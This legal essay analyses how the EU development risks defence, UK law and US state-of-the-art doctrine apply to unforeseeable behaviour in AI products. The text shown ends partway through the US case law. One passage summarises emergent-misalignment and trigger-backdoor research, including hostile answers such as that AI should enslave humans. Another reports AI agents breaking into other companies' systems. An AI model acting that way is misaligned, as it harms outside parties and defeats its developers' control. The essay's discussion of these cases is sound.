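# The development risks defence and unforeseeable behaviour in AI systems

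## The 1985 directive: an excuse for defects nobody could discover

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause. Under an exception in European law called the development risks defence, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it sold the product did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawmakers wrote the exception with medicines in mind. AI systems now raise the question again because they can do things their makers neither intended nor foresaw.

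Suppose a company sells a delivery robot that steers itself along pavements. Its engineers trained the steering software on millions of recorded journeys instead of writing a rule for every situation, and the software learned its own way of telling a clear path from a blocked one. The robot passes every test the company can devise. Then one wet evening it mistakes the reflection in a shop window for open pavement, speeds up and breaks a pedestrian's leg. Nobody at the company predicted this, and no engineer can point to the line of code responsible. This is an example of emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that the developers of a trained system neither specified nor predicted.

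In a negligence claim, the pedestrian would have to show that the company was careless, and perhaps it was not. Under strict liability, the company can be liable even if it took care. The European version comes from the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 25 July 1985* (1985), cited as Directive 85/374/EEC. Article 1 makes the producer (a term that covers manufacturers and some importers and sellers) liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. Article 4 requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

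Under Article 6, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the producer presented it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when it went into circulation. A robot that runs into pedestrians probably fails that test, but the test is awkward to apply to it. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that products with AI components exhibit "behavior", whereas traditional products had static conditions, and that the law has behavioural standards for people but none for products. A crack in a brake hose is a static condition, while a robot may steer well on a million journeys and badly on one.

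The development risks defence comes into play only if a court finds the robot defective. Izquierdo Grau (2024) insists on this order in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, and finds that some writers on driverless cars blur it. They expect the defence to matter a great deal for learning algorithms, but they include in it considerations such as the cost and feasibility of a safer car, which bear on whether the car is defective at all. The defence concerns the narrower question of whether anyone could have discovered that the product was unsafe.

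### Thalidomide and the compromise

Izquierdo Grau traces the defence to thalidomide, which a German laboratory sold over the counter from 1957 under the name Contergan, as a calming and anti-inflammatory remedy. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea, and some 4,000 babies had malformations as a result. By his account, the laboratory had run no clinical trials on animals or humans beforehand. That makes thalidomide an odd origin for a rule about undiscoverable defects, since failing to look for a defect doesn't show that it couldn't have been found. Still, the scandal forced legislators to confront whether the victims or the manufacturer should bear the loss when a product turns out to be dangerous in a way that no one suspected.

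On 9 September 1976, the European Commission originally proposed making producers liable even for defects that the science of the day could not have revealed. Under this rule, known as hindsight liability, a court judges the product by what people know at the trial rather than what anyone could have known at the sale. Three years later the European Parliament proposed an exception for defects that the producer could prove were undetectable when the product reached the market.

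The idea also had backers in Britain. In a 1980 House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *product liability ecc report*, a speaker described a proposed defence for cases where "the producer could not have been aware that it was defective", adding that he was putting it loosely. The loose wording turned out to matter, because it is easier to show that a producer could not have been aware of a defect than that science could not have revealed it.

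Member states disagreed over Parliament's exception, and a later draft dropped it again. The final 1985 text was a compromise. Under Article 7(e), a producer is not liable if it proves that, when the product went into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was "not such as to enable" anyone to discover the defect. Under Article 15(1)(b), any member state may deny its producers this defence. Luxembourg and Finland denied it for all products. Spain denied it for medicines and food, and France and Germany made exceptions covering blood products and pharmaceuticals.

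The preamble to the 1985 directive reflects the compromise behind it. One recital justifies liability without fault as the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern technology fairly. A later one gives fair apportionment of risk as the reason for allowing producers defences, and another acknowledges that some member states may feel this particular defence unduly restricts consumer protection. The directive also left the defence open to change. A state that wanted to abolish it by new legislation had to notify the Commission and wait nine months, plus a further eighteen if the Commission responded with a proposal to amend the directive. Article 15(3) required the Commission to report after ten years so that the Council could decide whether to repeal Article 7(e). The Council never repealed it, and the 1985 rules continue to govern products that reach the market before 9 December 2026,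 when a 2024 directive with new wording takes over.

### What the producer has to prove

The leading judgment on Article 7(e) arose from a dispute about British drafting. The United Kingdom implemented the directive through the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but section 4(1)(e) did not copy the wording of Article 7(e). It gave the producer a defence if the state of knowledge was not such that "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. Peers accepted the clause very reluctantly, so that the Act would pass before the session ended. The Commission thought the clause seriously weakened the directive. It argued that comparing the defendant with other producers in the same trade would excuse a company for taking its industry's customary precautions, and so turn strict liability back into negligence.

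The case reached the European Court of Justice as *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The judges first had to determine what Article 7(e) required, and their answer proceeds in steps.

The burden of proof is on the producer, so the company has to show that nobody could have discovered the robot's fault. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company loses.

The company must show that scientific and technical knowledge, "including the most advanced level", could not have revealed the defect. The practices and safety standards of its industry do not count. Even if every maker of delivery robots ran the same ten tests and all ten missed the fault, the defence would fail when an eleventh test known to science would have caught it.

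The standard is also objective. The Court looked to the state of knowledge that the law presumes a producer to have, not to what the particular producer knew or could have known. A firm with three engineers is therefore held to the same standard as a very large one.

A further limit favours the producer, because the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The Court found this requirement implicit in the wording of Article 7(e) and said little more about it, except that it raised difficulties national courts would have to resolve.

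Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, the court's adviser in the case, had compared research by an American university scientist, published in English in an international journal, with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. He thought it would be unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to know about the Manchurian paper. But he also said that once even one isolated expert opinion warning of the danger is properly in circulation, the risk is no longer unforeseeable, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by pointing out that most scientists disagree.

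The Manchurian journal is now a dated example of inaccessible knowledge. Izquierdo Grau observes that machine translation and AI have made scientific knowledge easier to access, so it is harder to plead ignorance of it. For AI developers, a more realistic example is a finding that a rival laboratory has kept secret. Under the Court's test, that finding would count against the laboratory that made it, but presumably not against other companies, which had no access to it.

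The verb "enable" is harder to interpret, because knowledge can enable the discovery of a defect that nobody has yet discovered. If engineers had published a method for finding reflections that fool a vision system, the company can hardly claim that the fault was undiscoverable given the state of knowledge, even if nobody had run the method on this robot. The European Court of Justice also made no allowance for expense. A developer might fairly object that enough simulated journeys would eventually reveal almost any bad behaviour, which would make the defence useless for software. The judges had no reason to consider this objection in 1997, and their reasoning does not resolve it.

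The Commission lost the case, for reasons that had little to do with this test. Britain agreed that Article 7(e) was objective and argued only that section 4(1)(e) meant the same. The Court found that the British clause put the burden of proof on the producer and did not restrict the knowledge to be considered. The Commission had produced no British judgment that misread the clause, and section 1(1) of the Act required judges to construe it in conformity with the directive. The clause therefore survived because British judges were expected to give it the directive's meaning, whatever its wording.

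### Infected blood in Amsterdam and London

None of this settles whether "the defect" means the fault in the particular item that injured the claimant or the type of fault, which may occur in some items and not in others. Two courts gave different answers in infected blood cases within about two years.

In *Scholten v Sanquin*, which the Amsterdam district court decided in 1999, a patient had contracted HIV from blood he received during heart surgery. The donor had given the blood so soon after catching the virus that the tests then in use could not detect it. Sanquin, the Dutch blood supply foundation, put the chance of such an infection at about one in a million. The court still held that the blood was defective, because the Dutch public did not know of that risk and could expect its blood supply to be free of HIV. But it found Sanquin not liable under the development risks defence, because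 no available test would have revealed the virus in that donation.

*A v National Blood Authority* came before the High Court in London in 2001. More than a hundred people had contracted hepatitis C from transfusions given after the Consumer Protection Act came into force in March 1988. Doctors had known for years that a small share of donated blood carried an unidentified form of hepatitis. Until a screening test existed, nobody could tell which bags were infected, and routine screening in Britain began only in September 1991. The blood authorities argued that the defect in each bag had therefore been undiscoverable.

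Mr Justice Burton rejected the argument, relying on the directive rather than the British wording. He held that the directive's defence protects producers against unknown risks. Once the existence of a defect is part of accessible knowledge, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, even if it cannot identify the defective items. He accepted that an occasional fault in an otherwise sound product line might qualify for the defence once, but only before anyone knew that such faults occurred. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 1995 about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. Bottlers knew that such cracks existed, although inspection could not reliably find them.

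The Amsterdam reading is consistent with the wording of the directive. Article 4 makes the victim prove "the defect" in the product that did the damage, and it is natural to give the phrase the same meaning in Article 7. But the reading does not explain why strict liability should give way where it is most useful. This favours Burton's reading, because a blood service that knows roughly how many of its bags are infected can insure itself or compensate the recipients of those bags out of its budget, while a recipient can do nothing about the risk.

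His judgment is a first-instance decision, which limits its authority. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), another High Court judge also criticised the sharp line Burton had drawn between standard products and rogue ones, but that criticism concerned the meaning of defect, not his account of the defence.

### A developer who knows that models misbehave

The maker of the delivery robot is in a position similar to the blood service's. It knows that trained systems sometimes behave in ways nobody predicted, but it cannot tell whether or when this robot will.

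Under the Amsterdam reading, the company would have a reasonable chance of success. The court would ask whether any method available at the time of sale could have revealed that this robot mistook reflections for open pavement. General awareness that vision systems make strange mistakes would not defeat the defence, just as general awareness of HIV did not defeat Sanquin's. The company would still have to prove that no such method was accessible anywhere, which is hard to do.

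On the London reading, whether the defence is available depends on how one describes the risk. If the risk is that "trained models sometimes do unexpected and harmful things", every AI developer has known of it for years, so the defence is never available. But almost no developer will have known that "this robot accelerates towards a particular kind of reflection on wet evenings". Burton did not have to choose between broad and narrow descriptions, because he was dealing with a specific risk of a recognised illness, from a recognised source, at a frequency that doctors could estimate. The closest counterpart for AI is a documented class of failure. If researchers had already reported that glare and reflections mislead vision systems, the robot's maker would be in the same position as the blood authorities. If nobody had recorded that kind of failure, Burton's allowance for the first occurrence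 might still protect the maker.

Izquierdo Grau describes the risk most broadly. He argues that unpredictability is an implicit risk in any product that incorporates AI, so a producer cannot call it unknown. He reports that most of the few scholars who have addressed the question also oppose letting producers use the defence for an algorithm's unpredictable decisions. The position is coherent, but it amounts to abolishing the defence for AI by interpretation, and legislators who wanted that result could have enacted it through the opt-out. He argues less convincingly that a driverless car's decisions are more predictable because they are based on data from its own journeys and those of the rest of the fleet. A decision can follow entirely from data, as the robot's mistake did from its training data, and still surprise everyone who built the system.

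The analogy with blood fails in one respect that counts against developers. Testing one bag of blood reveals nothing about the next, but every copy of a trained model is the same until someone changes it, so a fault found in one copy is present in all of them. In that sense a flawed model resembles thalidomide more than it resembles an infected bag. The developer can look for faults by running the same model through as many trials as it likes before selling any copies, which the blood services could not do with blood.

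Under Article 7(b) of the 1985 directive, a producer also escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, such as a robot that learned harmful behaviour on the streets, its producer could try that argument first and might not need the development risks defence.

### The United Kingdom

Because Britain has left the European Union, the 2024 directive does not bind it. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 remains in force, including section 4(1)(e). In 1997 the European Court of Justice accepted that clause partly because British judges had to interpret it in light of the 1985 directive. That safeguard is less secure now that Britain is outside the Union, and critics could again object that the clause's wording invites a comparison with what other producers would have found.

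The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing product liability and set out the scope of its work in *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). It noted that AI is opaque "even to experts or AI developers", and that AI's autonomy and adaptiveness may make a defect hard to establish under a test based on what people are entitled to expect. It added that the law assesses defects at the time of supply, so new technologies may have latent defects for which no claim is available. The document lists a "State of the Art" defence among its seven issues for review, but the term there refers to the rule that a product is not defective merely because a safer one came along later. None of the seven issues names the development risks defence.

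The consultation paper followed on 8 October 2026. According to the summary of its proposals on the Law Commission's *Product liability* page, the existing defences would stay, with updates so that they work for digital products, so the development risks defence would survive. Some update is hard to avoid, because section 4(1)(e) depends on whether a producer could have found the defect while the product was under its control, and a company that can alter its software every week still has control after the sale.

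Other proposals would change how much the defence matters. AI systems would count as products whether built into a machine or downloaded, which would cover developers who can now argue that they supply no product. Where a claimant faces exceptional difficulty with evidence, the court would presume a defect unless the producer disproved it. For an opaque AI system, this could shift the main dispute from whether the product was defective to whether anyone could have discovered the defect. The Law Commission also proposes to extend the cut-off for claims from ten years to 25 in cases of latent harm. Science is most likely to have missed harms that take decades to surface, so producers could plausibly raise the defence in more of the claims that reach court.

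These proposals are provisional. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to send its final recommendations to Parliament late that year.

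## The 2024 directive: AI systems that develop unexpected behaviour

EU legislators have already decided several points on which the Law Commission is still consulting. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. As first published, it applied to products that reached the market after 9 December, so neither directive covered those that reached it on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

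Article 4(1) counts software as a product, which ends a long argument about whether the 1985 rules covered it. The details are in the recitals, numbered explanations before the articles that guide courts but cannot override the articles. In Recital 13, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the September 2024 text of the same law, treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, whether customers store the system on a device or use it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it in the course of business, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for it.

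Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so it is unclear whether the directive covers chatbots. In *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, Izquierdo Grau (2026) imagines a user with a fever who asks a chatbot on their phone for medical advice. He argues that the phone's maker would not be liable for the answer, and he doubts that the directive covers a chatbot supplied as a service unless a physical product depends on it. That doubt is hard to reconcile with recital 13, which expressly covers software supplied as a service. A better argument against liability is that the harm came from information. Courts will have to decide whether a generated answer is more like a page of an e-book or the output of a faulty machine. The delivery robot is an easier case because its software moves a machine.

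Article 7 keeps the old test of defect and adds that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Under Article 7(2)(c), courts must consider "the effect on the product of any ability to continue to learn" after it reaches the market. Suppose the robot keeps adjusting its steering as it works, and by May has learned to cut across a cycle lane to save time. Under the 1985 directive, the company could argue that the robot was safe when it was sold. Under the 2024 directive, a court can also consider how safe the robot was when it left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after the sale.

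Scholars disagree about when learned behaviour amounts to a defect. Izquierdo Grau reports that one would compare the machine's risk with that of a human doing the same job, while others ask whether the manufacturer had a reasonable alternative that would have avoided the behaviour. The victim may not have to prove a defect in full, because under Article 10 a court presumes one after an obvious malfunction, and also where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The court also presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records. A company that cannot rebut these presumptions will turn to the defences in Article 11.

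Article 11(1)(c) excuses a company if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence where the cause is software, a missing safety update, a connected service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. The company therefore cannot rely on the argument that its robot learned the behaviour after reaching the market. Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development risks defence and makes the objective standard of the 1997 judgment explicit. Article 11(2) does not affect that defence, so the company can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered that the robot would learn the behaviour.

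### Recital 32 and recital 52

Recital 32 comes close to ruling that argument out, because it provides that a company whose product has "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Recital 52, however, excuses a company that proves that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect, and it makes no exception for AI. Read literally, the two recitals conflict when unexpected behaviour causes harm and the company can prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

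A court could reconcile recital 32 with the development risks defence by applying the recital only to the question of defect. The recital explains Article 7, so perhaps it means only that a company cannot avoid a finding of defect by arguing that nobody foresaw the robot's behaviour. The court would then consider the development risks defence under its own test. The words "remain liable" don't fit this reading well, since a company with a successful defence does not remain liable.

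Alternatively, a court could rely on the word "develop". A robot that keeps learning develops new behaviour, whereas the robot that mistook a shop window for open pavement had that fault from the start, and its model never changed. The defence would then be available for fixed models but not for learning ones. Izquierdo Grau similarly confines Article 7(2)(c) to what he calls generative AI, by which he means systems that keep learning from their surroundings. But many chatbots that are generative in the ordinary sense run on a model that stays the same between releases, and a fixed model's behaviour can be just as unexpected to its makers.

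The defence probably survives for both. A recital cannot override an article, and Article 11(2) was the obvious place for legislators to exclude AI if they had wanted to. In a 2024 article on the Commission's proposal for the directive, Izquierdo Grau concluded instead that a manufacturer cannot plead development risks while the product is within its control. That view is difficult to maintain under the final text, because Article 11(1)(e) refers to the period of control, and the reference would be pointless if no manufacturer in control could use the defence.

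### Which date counts

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control of a product when it makes or authorises changes to it, or when it is able to supply software updates, even if it never does.

Suppose the company sells its robots in January 2027 and steers them with a model on its own servers. In March, one robot injures a pedestrian. In June, a researcher publishes the first description of how wet shop windows fool the model, but the company changes nothing. In September, another robot injures someone. Assume for now that nobody could have found the fault before June.

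The company's liability depends on the word "or" in Article 11(1)(e), which requires it to prove that the defect was undiscoverable when the product reached the market "or" during the period of control. If the "or" gives the company a choice, it can rely on the January release date and escape both claims, even though anyone could have read about the fault three months before the September injury. If the "or" only sets which date applies to which kind of product, a company that keeps control must prove that the defect stayed undiscoverable after release, and it loses the September claim.

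The stricter reading, which denies the company the choice, is the better one, although no court has yet ruled on it. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. Article 7(2)(e) also pairs the two dates, and there the later one plainly matters when the manufacturer keeps control. It would be odd to judge the robot's safety as of September and the company's defence as of January. The wording does give some support for allowing the choice. The same "or" appears in Article 18 and recital 59, so it is unlikely to be a drafting error, and a list of alternatives usually lets a defendant prove any one of them.

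The stricter reading needs a limit, however. Read very literally, it would let the June publication defeat the company's defence to the March claim too, because the company still controls the model in June. That would be liability in hindsight, which the defence exists to prevent, so a sensible court would consider only what was known up to the time of the injury.

If instead the model sits on a chip inside each robot and the company cannot change it, the company's control ends with the sale. The knowledge available in January then decides both the March and September claims, and the company is excused from both. The September victim could still sue for negligence under national law, which Article 2(4) preserves, and argue that the company should have warned its customers or recalled the robots. The result would differ for a robot sold in August, because that sale falls after the publication.

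| If nobody could have found the fault before June 2027 | Injury in March | Injury in September |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, company may choose the release date | Excused | Excused |
| Hosted model, knowledge counts up to the injury | Excused | Liable |
| Model the company cannot update, sold in January | Excused | Excused |

Retraining can also reset the date used to assess the defence. Under recital 40, a substantial change made by an update, or by an AI system's own continuous learning, counts as a new release on the day it happens. If the company had retrained its model in July in a way that increased the danger, the defence would depend on the scientific knowledge available in July, however the "or" is interpreted. The ten-year period for bringing claims would also start again.

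### Undiscovered or undiscoverable

The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the fault before June. The discussion above assumed that nobody could, but the June publication proves only that nobody had described it. A fault in an AI system can be discoverable long before anyone describes it.

Training an AI system on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Training on secure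 code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

Later work made the effect easier to produce and to detect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect at rates of up to 40% by training models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as bad medical advice. They also reproduced it in a model with only half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity that helped to predict which models would misbehave, and could largely undo the damage with a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

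A company that had sold a model trained on such code in January 2025, a month before the first paper, would have a respectable argument that the behaviour was undiscoverable. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected, and knowledge arguably includes having some reason to look. But the discovery required no new instrument or theory, since anyone with access to the model could have typed in a question and read the answer.

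The second argument is stronger. The defence in Article 11(1)(e) depends on what existing knowledge made it possible to discover, and the 1997 judgment on the old defence gave no weight to what producers actually did. If it were enough that nobody had thought of the problem, a company could rely on its industry's failure to investigate, which is close to the excuse of customary practice that the judgment ruled out.

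This revives the objection that the defence would never succeed because enough testing would reveal almost any fault, which goes too far because testing can miss faults that are rare or need a particular trigger. If a model misbehaves in 6% of its answers, and its answers are independent, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 answers is 0.94 to the power of 100, or about 0.2%. Routine testing would catch that fault even if testers did not know what to look for. If the fault appears once in a million answers, a tester needs about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model gave harmful answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger could ask ordinary questions indefinitely and find nothing.

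Under a workable rule, the defence would therefore fail if known kinds of test, run on the scale that the knowledge of the time suggested, would probably have exposed the fault. The company in the example would probably lose, but a company whose system showed a fault only in response to an unknown trigger might win. The question is easier for emergent misalignment because the effect is well documented by January 2027, so a developer who trains a model on a narrow task without checking for it cannot claim that the result was undiscoverable.

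### Whether the defence should cover AI at all

Some scholars would avoid these difficulties by refusing producers the defence. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), by an expert group advising the Commission, recommended refusing it where producers could predict that unforeseen developments might occur. Izquierdo Grau similarly argues that unpredictability is a known risk of AI. The legislators had the group's advice but kept the defence. According to Izquierdo Grau, most respondents to the Commission's consultation opposed deleting it.

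Erdélyi argues instead that makers cannot answer for what self-learning produces. This argument has some force for a machine that learns in its owner's home after the maker has lost all contact with it, but much less for a hosted system, whose maker can watch what it learns and stop it. Izquierdo Grau adds that the AI provider still controls the data and methods by which a product learns, and so can correct errors. Under Recital 50, manufacturers that keep control should remain liable for defects that machine-learning algorithms produce after the sale, which also counts against Erdélyi's view. However, the recital explains why manufacturers lose the later-defect excuse, so a company could still argue that a particular result of learning was undiscoverable.

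### National exceptions and the December deadline

Whether the defence is available may also depend on the country. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have ended member states' right to deny the defence, but the Council, where national governments sit, restored it. Article 18 lets a state keep an existing rule denying the defence if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new rule must limit it to specific categories of products, justify it by a public interest such as health or security, and show that it is proportionate. It must then wait up to six months while the Commission considers a non-binding opinion. AI systems, or some class of them, could presumably be such a category.

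Most national drafts keep the country's earlier position on the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, records that Finland will continue to deny the defence for all products, so an AI developer there is liable even for a defect that nobody could have found. Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany denies it for genetically engineered products. Germany's separate 1976 liability rules for medicines can continue under Article 2(4). Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's review, lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden among the states whose drafts retain the defence. Neither firm mentions an exception for AI. Reed Smith found no public progress on a new law in Luxembourg or Spain, which both had exceptions under the old directive.

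Many states will be late in implementing the directive. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven at an early stage, including Austria, and five with no known activity. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that consultation on an Austrian draft had closed on 12 November, but the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive does not bind private companies until a state has turned it into national law. Until then, an injured Austrian would have to sue under the old statute, which courts must interpret in line with the new directive as far as the statute's wording allows. Faegre Drinker expects Northern Ireland, unlike the rest of the United Kingdom, to implement the directive because of the Belfast Agreement.

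### Agents that entered other companies' systems

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) damaged confidence in their makers' controls. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over the summer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

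This looks like the sort of unexpected behaviour that recital 32 addresses, but most of the victims would get nothing under the new directive. Only natural persons can claim under Article 5, so a company whose servers an agent has entered has no claim of its own. The damage must also be death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the victim does not use exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. Recital 20 distinguishes destroyed from leaked data, and recital 24 excludes purely financial loss and breaches of privacy. Someone whose medical records an agent had copied would need to rely on data protection law.

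A developer could also plead under Article 11(1)(a) that it had neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. Under Article 4(9), a company puts a product into service when it first uses it commercially in the Union without having marketed it before. A claimant might argue that a company's commercial use of its own unreleased model qualifies, since Article 4(10) includes companies that develop products for their own use. But it is doubtful whether a test counts as use, and a test run outside the Union would not qualify. If the claim fails at this stage, the developer does not need the development risks defence.

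These gaps revived interest in the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022 for fault-based claims and later abandoned. The proposal would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under some conditions, presume that the provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it was likely to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission withdrew it on 6 October. In December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

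The dispute returned to Parliament on 22 October 2026. In the Socialists and Democrats' *S&Ds on AI governance*, the group's vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a mistake and asked the Commission to revive the proposal. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that national governments had been reluctant to proceed, and that the AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, and the new product liability directive already covered some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a "different planet" for demanding more regulation while European developers fell behind. In an interview shortly beforehand, Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating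 victims.

Benifei is right about fines, but the withdrawn directive would have helped only some victims. It would have made fault easier to prove, which would have helped against a laboratory that carelessly left a test connected to the internet. It would have done little for someone injured by behaviour that no careful developer could have discovered, because there would have been no fault to prove. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a wider law that also covers the testing and development of AI, according to Stanciuc. Such a law could cover models that never go on sale, but its drafters would have to decide again whether to excuse a developer for behaviour that nobody could have discovered.

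## United States law: what the maker could have known

American law has no single counterpart to the development risks defence. Product liability is mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case. Arguments about what anyone could have known are loosely called "state of the art", a phrase lawyers use for three different arguments with very different effects.

If the pedestrian with the broken leg sues the delivery robot's maker in an American court, the company might argue that every other maker trains and tests its software the same way. This argument from industry custom is the weakest of the three. A jury may treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but custom rarely decides a case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even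 though tug owners did not generally supply radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

The company might argue instead that nobody could have built a safer robot at the time. The Texas Supreme Court considered this kind of argument in *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), after a man fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch to stop the engine if the driver fell out. The court let the seller show that such switches were not available when it sold the boat. The danger of propellers was already well known, so the dispute was only about whether a remedy existed.

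The third argument, that nobody could have known of the danger, is the closest to the European defence. It can defeat a claim that the company failed to warn, since nobody can warn of an unknowable danger. In states that count only foreseeable risks, it can also defeat a claim about the robot's design.

### The claimant's burden

In many American states, the injured person must prove that somebody could have discovered the defect, whereas in Europe the producer must prove that nobody could have. The difference comes from how American lawyers define a defect. Their definition draws heavily on the Restatements, which are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body. The Restatements do not bind courts, but courts often adopt them.

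Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) makes the seller of a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition liable even if the seller took "all possible care", but the drafters' comments soften this strict rule. Under comment j, a seller has to warn of a hidden danger only if it knew of the danger or should have known of it using "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". Comment k protects the sellers of some products that nobody yet knows how to make safe, provided that they prepare the products properly and give proper warnings. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could do serious damage but was justified because rabies is fatal. Comment k mostly concerns known risks that are worth taking, and few AI products prevent anything as serious as a fatal disease, so AI developers may find it hard to rely on.

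Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, in which case the maker is liable however careful it was. A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the product's "foreseeable risks of harm", and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The test for warnings is similar, with a reasonable warning in place of the alternative design. Comment m confirms that makers are not liable for unforeseeable risks under the design and warning tests, but it also treats them as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, even if they did not do that testing.

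The pedestrian probably could not avoid the question of foreseeability by alleging a manufacturing defect. The argument would be that the company intended to build a robot that avoids people, and this one hit somebody, so it departed from its intended design. But courts use this category for individual units that come out wrong, such as a cracked bottle, and every copy of the robot's model is the same as the one the company meant to ship. If falling short of the maker's hopes were enough, almost every bad design would count as a manufacturing defect.

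Two other routes are more promising. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) explains that courts also use a consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect. A court can also infer a defect from the accident itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court could find fault without examining the underlying data. A robot that accelerates into a pedestrian is a similar case.

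### Asbestos, antibiotics and weedkiller

The leading cases on unknowable risks concern substances that harmed people slowly. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases and the families of workers who had died sued the manufacturers in New Jersey. The companies argued that until the 1960s medical science had not recognised the danger to people who handled asbestos insulation. The state's Supreme Court struck out this defence before trial. It reasoned that strict liability depends on the product's safety, not the maker's conduct, so what the maker could have known was irrelevant. It added that manufacturers could spread the cost through their prices, that liability would encourage safety research, and that juries would struggle to determine what scientists could have known decades earlier.

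The court assumed for the sake of argument that the danger was unknowable, but nobody had proved this, and the workers maintained that the evidence went back to the 1930s. Asbestos is therefore about as odd a basis for a rule on unknowable hazards as thalidomide was in Europe.

The same court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had taken Declomycin, a tetracycline antibiotic, as a small child in the early 1960s, and it had turned her teeth grey. The court held that a manufacturer's liability should generally depend on what was knowable when it distributed the drug. The court did not overrule *Beshada*, but restricted it "to the circumstances giving rise to its holding", with little explanation.

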